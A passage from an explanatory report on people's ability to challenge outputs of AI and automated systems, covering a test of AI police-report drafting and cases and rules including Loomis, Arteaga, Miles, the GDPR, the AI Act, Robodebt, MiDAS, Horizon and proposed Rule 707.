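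Their own test, published in November 2026, used 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes. They had four systems list events such as an arrest, a search or the use of a Taser, and transcribe what people said. Another AI model then judged whether the recording supported each listed event. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sampled events.

| System | Events the footage did not support | Speech missed or attributed to the wrong kind of speaker |
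|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The speaker errors in the second column may be the more worrying ones. The systems only had to classify each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or somebody else, and the best of them still failed for more than a quarter of utterances. If two men are shouting in the street, it matters a great deal that the report does not attribute one man's threats to the other. The systems were also least accurate at detecting events in recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, which are likely to include many of the incidents that later lead to a dispute.

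These results are not error rates for police reports, because no police force uses these systems in this way and the recordings were mostly footage that news outlets had selected and edited. The 27 recordings are too few to rank the systems reliably, and Mustafa and Husain ran each system only once. "Unsupported" also covers duplicates, partly supported events and cases where the judge was unsure, and an event may have happened even if the camera did not capture it. Still, the results are poor enough to justify Mustafa and Husain's recommendation that a person should check every output against the footage before it goes into a record.

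### An invented citation and an omitted sentence

That kind of check works well for things the software has added. Each event in the test came with a start and end time, so a reviewer could go straight to that part of the recording and see whether an officer drew a Taser. Similarly, a reader can check an invented citation by searching for the name of the case.

An omission is hard to notice because the text contains nothing to check. Suppose a man punches another man outside a bar and tells the arresting officer that the other man had pulled a knife. The draft police report describes the punch and the arrest accurately but leaves out the remark about the knife. A prosecutor who checks every sentence of the report against the video will find them all true and may still miss the omission.

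To find a remark missing from the report, a reviewer has to watch the whole recording. If the software lists 20 events from a 40-minute video and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer can verify them all in 20 minutes, but looking for omissions takes at least 40. The software then saves no time on reviewing the footage, so a busy department is likely to skip the search for omissions. The reviewer also has to decide which of the many things missing from any report should have been in it. There is no database to check that decision against, and two honest officers may disagree.

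Omissions are difficult to measure even in an experiment. The percentages of unsupported events don't count events the systems failed to report, so a system could improve its score by reporting only the most obvious ones. Mustafa and Husain therefore also used a measure that counts missed events, and the best system scored 63 out of 100. But two other AI models had proposed the list of correct events before people reviewed it. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that an event neither model noticed could be missing from that list.

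Invented citations do harm, and courts are right to punish them. But they attract most of the attention because they are easy to prove, and this may influence which faults software companies fix first. If a new version invents fewer cases but omits just as many relevant facts, there will be far fewer scandals but only somewhat fewer errors.

The man who made the remark about the knife is the person most likely to notice that it is missing from the report. He knows what he said and has good reason to want it included. To use that knowledge, he has to see the report, learn that software drafted it, and get the recording while it can still affect his case.

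## What a person needs in order to contest an output

The man whose remark about the knife is missing from a police report knows what is wrong with it, but that won't help him if he first sees the report after pleading guilty. *Contestability* is the affected person's practical ability to learn of an output, challenge it and have its effects undone. It depends on six conditions.

1. Notice: the person learns that an agency used a tool and what the tool produced.
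2. Reasons: the person gets an account of the result that they or their lawyer can answer.
3. Access: they can check the data about them and, where it matters, how the tool works.
4. A forum: a court or official can examine the output and reverse the decision.
5. Time and help: they can prepare a challenge before the deadline, with a lawyer or an expert if they need one.
6. A remedy: winning also corrects whatever followed from the output, such as a debt or a score copied into another file.

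Missing just one of these can defeat a challenge. Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after a face match, learned about the search only when it was too late to sue.

If each of the six conditions held for 80% of people, and the conditions were independent, only $0.8^6$, or about 26%, of people would meet all six. The real share would probably be higher, because the same people tend to lack several conditions at once. But an agency that checked each condition separately could report 80% for each and not notice how few people can bring a challenge.

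### Published but impossible to contest

Transparency means that information about a system is available, and an explanation is an account of how the system reached a particular result. Both can help someone contest an output, but neither is enough by itself.

A person may be unable to contest a program's output even if the program's code, weights and test results are public. Suppose a city publishes these for a program that looks for fraudulent housing benefit claims. The city writes to a tenant that it has suspended her payments "following a review", but doesn't mention the program. She has 14 days to appeal, and the local legal advice service has a three-week waiting list. The appeal panel can only check whether officials followed the rules, which require them to suspend every claim that scores above 70, so it can't consider whether her score is wrong. Even if the panel restores her payments,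 her landlord may have evicted her by then.

OxRec, the Dutch risk score, had some of the same problems, because its published formulas did not reveal the errors in the software. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how governments regulate their own AI, cites research that describes Canada's public register of federal AI systems as letting people see the systems but not contest them.

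Some people can contest an output without an explanation of it. Alain Vizcay Osorio got his charges dropped by showing that he had been at work in Nebraska, and he didn't need to know how the software compared faces. A defendant can't refute a high risk score with an alibi, so he depends much more on finding out how the tool works.

### Loomis and the secret formula

The best-known American ruling on this problem is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years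 in prison and five years of supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how the tool weighed different facts. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the scores violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not check their accuracy, they described groups of offenders instead of him, and they took his sex into account.

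The justices rejected all of these arguments:

1. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and earlier rulings had condemned sentences based on reports that the defendant never saw. But Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge.
2. The report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his arrests, of which it counted 12. He could correct any mistakes in them, or argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.
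3. A score based on groups would be a problem if it determined the sentence. As one factor among several, it gives the judge more information with which to fit the sentence to the person.
4. Men reoffend more often than women, so taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate. Loomis had also not shown that the judge based the sentence on his sex.

The second step is the weakest. Loomis could have shown that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, but not whether the correction would change his COMPAS score. He also couldn't object that COMPAS gave too much weight to any particular fact, because he didn't know the weights.

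The justices had the same difficulty. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

### Can warnings replace access?

The court did not give defendants access to the method, but it restricted how judges could use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

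Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company has kept its method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
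- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

COMPAS's developer has said that he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

Warnings like these take little effort to add, and a defence lawyer can quote them in court. They may also stop a judge from treating a score as a measurement of the defendant. But judges and prosecutors can disregard them, as Loomis's own case suggests. His report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were a factor in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them as one reason for ruling out probation.

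The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. For the same reason, the justices decided it made no difference that he had not seen the five new warnings. The judge may have been right, since Green and Chen's participants had a fair idea of how much a score had influenced them. But a judge whose sentence is under appeal has an obvious reason to play down that influence, and nobody else can check his account.

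Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, using "rely" to mean "depend". The distinction is hard to apply because if a judge gives the score any weight, it will determine the outcome of some of the closest cases.

A general warning also doesn't identify which scores are wrong. The official in the earlier example disagreed with a tool in 20 cases and switched to its answer in half of them. If a warning cuts that share to a quarter, the official adopts 2 of the tool's 8 wrong answers instead of 4, but only 3 of its 12 right answers instead of 6, and so gets 9 of the 20 cases right instead of 10. The warning would help if the tool were wrong in most of these disagreements, but a judge would have to know that, and Wisconsin had not yet done the validation study that might have shown it.

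The duty to give independent reasons is more useful than the warnings, because a higher court can review what the judge wrote. But a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the crime or the defendant's record as an independent reason. Knowing how much each fact had contributed to his scores would have helped Loomis more, but the trade secret covered that information.

### Thirteen requests about a face search

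In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court, explains how police came to suspect Arteaga. An investigator at a state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, whose search returned Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then each picked his photograph from a line-up. The manager had not been there during the robbery, but believed she had seen the robber in the shop before.

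Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the name of the software, its source code and error rates, any edits to the image, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph with its score and the list of leading candidates. The trial judge refused to order them to supply the rest. She reasoned that the software was outside the prosecutors' control and had only produced a photograph, while the witnesses had provided the grounds for the arrest. But the line-up depended on the face search, as in Porcha Woodruff's case.

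The Appellate Division reversed this decision in June 2023 and held that Arteaga was entitled to all 13 items. His expert had explained in detail why the defence needed them, and the judges found that the items were directly relevant to the reliability of the search and to his guilt or innocence.

Arteaga never got the information. According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the New York police had made the match and New Jersey's courts had no power over them. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. His aunt's friend, who he said could confirm his alibi, had died. He pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. No jury heard the evidence, and his plea doesn't establish whether the match was right.

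The ruling may have helped others. In a courthouse cell, a stranger who said he was going home because of the ruling hugged Arteaga. But Tamar Lerer, who heads the public defender's forensic science unit, said in 2024 that prosecutors were still not complying and were telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves.

### The narrower rule in Miles

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously limited what defendants can get automatically. Miles is charged with murder in a 2021 Jersey City shooting, though no witness has identified him as the killer. An informant watched street footage recorded near the scene, called one of the men in it "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. Police ran the man's profile picture through a face search. One set of results ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, and another had pictures of him in the first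 five places.

The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. The Supreme Court held that the judge should not have treated the list as a checklist, because what a defendant needs depends on the case. It still required prosecutors to disclose which tools police had used and how, and said that most defendants would need at least this basic information for a fair trial.

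| Information | Arteaga (2023) | Miles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Yes | Yes |
| Original image, edited copies and candidates | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst's report and qualifications | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates | Yes, and how they were calculated | Yes, at least the published ones |
| Source code | Yes | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |

For trade secrets, the court applied a test from an earlier case about DNA software. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must first give a good reason. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether an expert supports the request, how specific the request is and whether a court order could protect the company's secret. Miles had not shown such a need, and his lawyer admitted that he didn't know whether the source code would help.

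This is a sensible order for a face search. The defence can probably learn little from source code alone about how a trained model tells faces apart, and is likely to learn more from the original image and the other candidates, one of whom may be the real culprit. But the test would work badly for a fault like OxRec's swapped formulas. Nobody had a specific reason to suspect the swap, so a defendant would have struggled to show a particular need to look for it. A defendant who can't afford an expert will also find the test harder to meet.

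The justices left the trial judge to decide what happens if prosecutors again fail to produce the information. Prosecutors will have a strong reason to get the details from other agencies if the judge can exclude evidence the search led to. If the judge merely repeats the order, other defendants may end up in Arteaga's position.

### What a credit agency must explain

EU law deals with trade secrets differently. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically given the customer a poor rating. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not providing "meaningful information about the logic involved". This duty covers automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA judgment, these can include a score that largely determines what someone else decides. The court responsible for enforcing the Austrian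 ruling asked the CJEU what the agency had to do to comply.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, an analysis from a Swiss centre for banking law, summarises this as a duty to explain the algorithm but not to disclose it. Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy the duty, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Someone who learns that they were refused a contract because of two missed payments can look for proof that they paid, but a list of 300 weights would probably not help them.

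To contest an output, a person needs an explanation of the calculation the software actually applied. If the Dutch probation service had explained an OxRec score using the published formulas, it would have clearly explained a calculation that the software had not performed.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. National law can't replace this weighing with a general exemption for trade secrets, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes that an Austrian provision of this kind is contrary to EU law. These rules give a customer refused a €10 contract a stronger claim to an explanation than Loomis had when he faced prison.

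The protection is still limited. The authority needs staff who can understand the method, and the customer may never see the secret part. The separate directive for police forces and criminal courts does not give people as explicit a right to information about a tool's logic.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. It applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems that manage critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

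Article 86 gives a person a right only to an explanation. Anyone who wants to test the method or have the decision reversed needs another law. The right does not apply to systems that providers have exempted as merely preparatory, or where EU law already provides the same right. EU or national law can restrict it further.

A person also has to know about the system before they can ask about it. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. But for law enforcement, it refers to the police data directive, which lets countries delay or withhold some information to protect investigations.

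It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on them to determine which systems are high-risk. Anyone who invokes it before December 2027 can therefore expect to be told that no system qualifies yet. The wait may be longer for systems that public authorities already use.

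### Gaming and police methods

Companies keep their methods secret mainly to protect them from competitors. Public agencies worry instead that people will game a system they understand. If a benefits office revealed that its software flags cash deposits above €1,000, dishonest claimants would start depositing €900.

The risk that people will game the system is a serious objection to publishing the details of fraud detection, but a weaker one for most risk scores in court. A defendant can't change his age or the number of times police have arrested him. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, although it also uses a few facts that people could lie about, such as drug use and criminal friends. Courts use the PSA even though the points it assigns to each factor are public.

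The objection that people will game a tool if they know how it works is weaker still once the tool has produced an output, because the person contesting that output can no longer change the data behind it. They could tell others how the tool works, but a court can forbid this. The risk of gaming is therefore a better argument against telling everybody how a tool works than against telling one person who is challenging its result.

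Police forces also object that disclosure could expose their investigative methods, for example by showing criminals which images the software handles badly. However, most people already know that a hat or a mask makes a face harder to recognise, and learning the program's name would tell them little more. In the Miles case, the state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), argued mainly that the technology had played a minimal role and that prosecutors would not use it at trial. The defence wants to find out, among other things, how large that role was. Even the association accepted that defendants could learn how police had used the software, and it objected mostly to disclosing the source code.

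One compromise is to show the secret material only to the judge. This protects the secret well, but a judge without technical help may not recognise a fault, as Abrahamson's remarks about COMPAS suggest. Giving the material to a defence expert under a confidentiality order is usually better, since the expert can test the software and knows what would help the defendant. But the expert may not be allowed to discuss the details with the client, who might be the only person to notice that a fact is wrong. Agencies can also avoid part of the problem when they buy a tool. The New Jersey Monitor reports that some facial recognition companies make customers sign non-disclosure agreements, and a police force could refuse to buy on those terms.

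### How institutions respond to challenges

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people or groups made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The institutions responded by denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting ways of challenging them, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, or using concessions and delay strategically.

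Some of these responses also appear in New Jersey. In Arteaga's case, prosecutors said they could not provide information about another agency's search, and in Miles's they called facial recognition merely an "investigatory tool". An institution may make such an argument because it is true, so the argument alone is not evidence of bad faith. Either way, the defendant goes without the information if nobody else has to provide it.

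Pi and colleagues found that success was often partial or reversible. They recommend documenting harm early and keeping up pressure after a victory, since implementing it is a separate stage. What happened to Arteaga after his appeal fits this second recommendation. They also suggest basing challenges on procedural rights instead of technical disputes alone. Osorio's lawsuit does this, since it concerns what the detective told the court more than how well the software works.

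The 43 disputes can't show how often challenges succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented and mostly prominent cases. The sample also leaves out people who never learned that a tool had affected them, since they could not have started a dispute. Even the regulators among the challengers could not always enforce their decisions. Clearview AI did not comply with GDPR fines, and it has no offices or assets in the EU that authorities could seize.

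AI rules often give ordinary people fewer rights than the rules' existence suggests. Gaikwad and colleagues analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. For North Carolina's own systems, they found that duties to keep track of AI are in force, but that there is no AI-specific right to challenge an output or have it corrected. State agencies are supposed to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the document that imposes this duty expressly creates no enforceable right. Provisions on challenge and correction are only advisory, though a roadmap published in July 2026 schedules further steps for 2026 and 2027.

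This finding is about North Carolina, so it doesn't establish that the other 18 states lack such rights. Residents who lose a benefit can still use the ordinary appeal, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know that software was involved. US federal policy on notice has moved in the wrong direction. A 2024 memorandum directed agencies to give people notice, a chance to opt out, human review and an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal but removed the notice.

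## Who has to prove that the system was wrong

A person can know about a system's output, understand it and reach a court in time, and still lose because neither side can prove its case. A welfare recipient may have thrown away the payslips that would clear her, while the agency has only a calculation. The *burden of proof* decides such cases, because the side that bears it loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. A *presumption* is something a court or agency treats as true until someone produces evidence against it. An agency that presumes its software is right puts the burden on whoever disputes the result.

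The burden of proof matters most to people who never respond. They may have moved house, be ill or not understand the letter. Because they offer no evidence, the result depends on what the agency assumes without it.

### What silence means

Suppose two agencies each send out 10,000 debt notices, of which 1,000 are wrong. At both agencies, 40% of recipients reply, and everyone who replies to a wrong notice gets it cancelled. The first agency treats silence as an admission. An official at the second obtains the payroll records of everyone who doesn't reply and finds 90% of the remaining errors.

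| | Silence is an admission | Silence triggers a check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notices | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancelled after a reply | 400 | 400 |
| Cancelled after an official's check | 0 | 540 |
| Wrong debts that stand | 600 | 60 |

The two agencies use the same software with the same error rate, but the first does ten times as much harm because $u$ in the formula for harm is 0.6 at the first agency and 0.06 at the second.

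The second agency has to check 6,000 files, or about 11 for every wrong debt it cancels. At $50 a file, that is about $560 per wrong debt, which is reasonable if the debts run to thousands of dollars. But the agency's accounts will make the check look worse than it is. The first agency's errors appear in its budget as savings, because it spends nothing on checks and can also collect 600 debts that nobody owes, 540 more than the second.

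### A debt from half a year's work

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, it was meant to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, in which software took a person's income for a longer period, often a year, from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight.

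In this invented example with simplified rules, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

1. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 a fortnight.
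3. Somebody earning $1,000 would lose 50 cents on each of $900, or $450, and be entitled to $100.
4. She received $550, so the software finds that she was overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

$$\text{false debt} = 13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850$$

She owes nothing, and the software charges her $5,850. Every figure it started from was correct.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of ‘income averaging’ lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging is especially inaccurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The method was therefore least reliable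 for many of the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

### How Robodebt shifted the burden

Officials had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt, but they treated a mismatch as a lead. They investigated roughly 20,000 selected cases a year, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department automatically sent up to about 20,000 letters a week, and officials largely stopped collecting pay records themselves. If someone didn't reply or couldn't document their earnings, the department could base the debt on the averaged figure. The mismatch now served as proof instead of a lead, much as the face match allegedly did in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case.

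Recipients often had to find bank statements and payslips from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department made recipients find these documents even though it had the legal power to demand them itself. The Royal Commission, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, thought it unreasonable to expect people to establish what they had earned up to five years before, when nobody had told them they might need to. It usually makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can get the evidence more easily, which here was the department, since a former casual worker can't compel an old employer to search its files.

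The scheme drew many warnings. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the inquiry. Whiteford raised the problem in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

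From 2017, tribunal members also ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the department kept using averaging against other people. Someone who challenged a debt could win, but this did not help people who had paid without complaint.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote in the preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that there had been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

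When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, or roughly A$1,100 each if all 433,000 people share it equally.

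### Fraud findings in Michigan

In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, much as Robodebt treated silence as proof of a debt. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used MiDAS to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus repayment and interest.

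The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. This widely quoted rate covers only the first batch reviewed, and only fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong across all unemployment claims, or how much fraud it missed. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. By the end of its review, the agency had reversed 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which an official had been involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but even the second rate is far too high for an accusation of dishonesty.

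In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages if it violated their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

### The Post Office and its computers

Both agencies created these burdens through their own procedures. In England and Wales, the criminal courts already had a general presumption that computers work correctly, which was the legal background to the Post Office's prosecutions of the people who ran its branches.

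These people, known as subpostmasters, had to use an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as a real loss. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, was responsible for over 700 of the convictions.

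Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. They also had to show that there was no reason to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999.

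Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. In theory, the defendant's burden is light.

Subpostmasters could see the shortfall on the screen but not what had caused it. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster would not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The article also cites Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission had wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the operator and come from the operator's own input. If that were true, it would be fair to expect the operator to point out the fault, but subpostmasters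 who couldn't identify a fault in Horizon looked as if they had stolen the money.

For many accused subpostmasters, the best available evidence would have been that other subpostmasters also had unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office knew about those complaints, but an individual defendant usually didn't. Seema Misra's lawyers argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was to blame, and they asked for more data about it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, after a civil case had established that Horizon was unreliable. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the remaining convictions.

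### How much the presumption mattered

Whether the presumption caused these convictions is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, there is no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a subpostmaster. The government has mainly blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It argues in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that changing the presumption would not stop someone from misleading a court.

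The old rule might not have saved Misra either. Prosecutors could satisfy section 69 with a certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer, and the Post Office, which maintained for years that Horizon was robust, would probably have found someone to sign one.

But a presumption can affect a case without anyone citing it, because prosecutors don't prepare evidence that nobody requires. Section 69 would have required someone to vouch for Horizon in every contested case, and that person could have committed an offence by knowingly signing a false statement. Defence lawyers would also have had a named person to question. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office supported the repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it, which suggests it thought the rule made a difference. The presumption probably made the prosecutions easier to bring, while the failure to disclose known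 bugs did more to make them succeed.

Subpostmasters also faced other burdens of proof. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000, the judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost and had to pay legal costs of £321,000. That burden came from the law on signed accounts, so abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly would not necessarily have removed it.

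### Twenty months after the call for evidence

In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether to change the presumption, and the consultation closed in April. In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords who was frustrated by the wait, proposed bringing back section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the proposal after the minister suggested there might be another way to proceed.

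In March Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, told the Lords that he had met the minister and believed she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which set out how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. The bill became law as the Victims and Courts Act. Supporters of the amendment also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases, which would matter to someone in Castleton's position.

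Procedural rules may not be able to do everything the campaigners want. According to its June minutes, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law decides that. The committee was not discussing computer evidence, but the presumption is also part of the common law. If the same limit applies, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about their software but could not abolish the presumption.

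By September 2026 the Ministry of Justice had still not published its promised summary of the responses, and the presumption remained in force.

### The proposed American rule

The US federal courts have a different gap. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any AI tool the expert used, but the rule doesn't clearly apply if nobody calls an expert. The judge who chairs the committee responsible for these rules gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to the abstract in Legal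 Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. A party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to show that the evidence met the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The US Department of Justice cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

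Supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts were enough, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Many other critics objected to the words "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the words, taken literally, would cover any computer printout.

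The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers artificial intelligence instead of machines in general and requires reasonable notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show that it rarely makes mistakes.

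The committee decided to consult experts before publishing this draft. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts invited to its 15 October meeting in Boston struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

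The rule would also be narrower than the publicity suggests, because it concerns evidence at trial in federal courts. The federal evidence rules mostly don't apply to arrest warrants, bail hearings or sentencing, where face matches and risk scores have done much of the harm described so far. The rule wouldn't clearly cover a system like Horizon either, because the draft defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and accounting software mostly adds up transactions.

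### The cost of proving everything

The best reason to keep some presumption is that nearly every prosecution now involves a computer. If prosecutors had to prove that each phone, camera and database was working, cases would take longer and cost more, usually to confirm what nobody doubts. The Ministry of Justice mentions driving offences, which courts handle in very large numbers, and fraud cases with thousands of digital documents. Delay also harms innocent defendants, some of whom wait for trial in jail.

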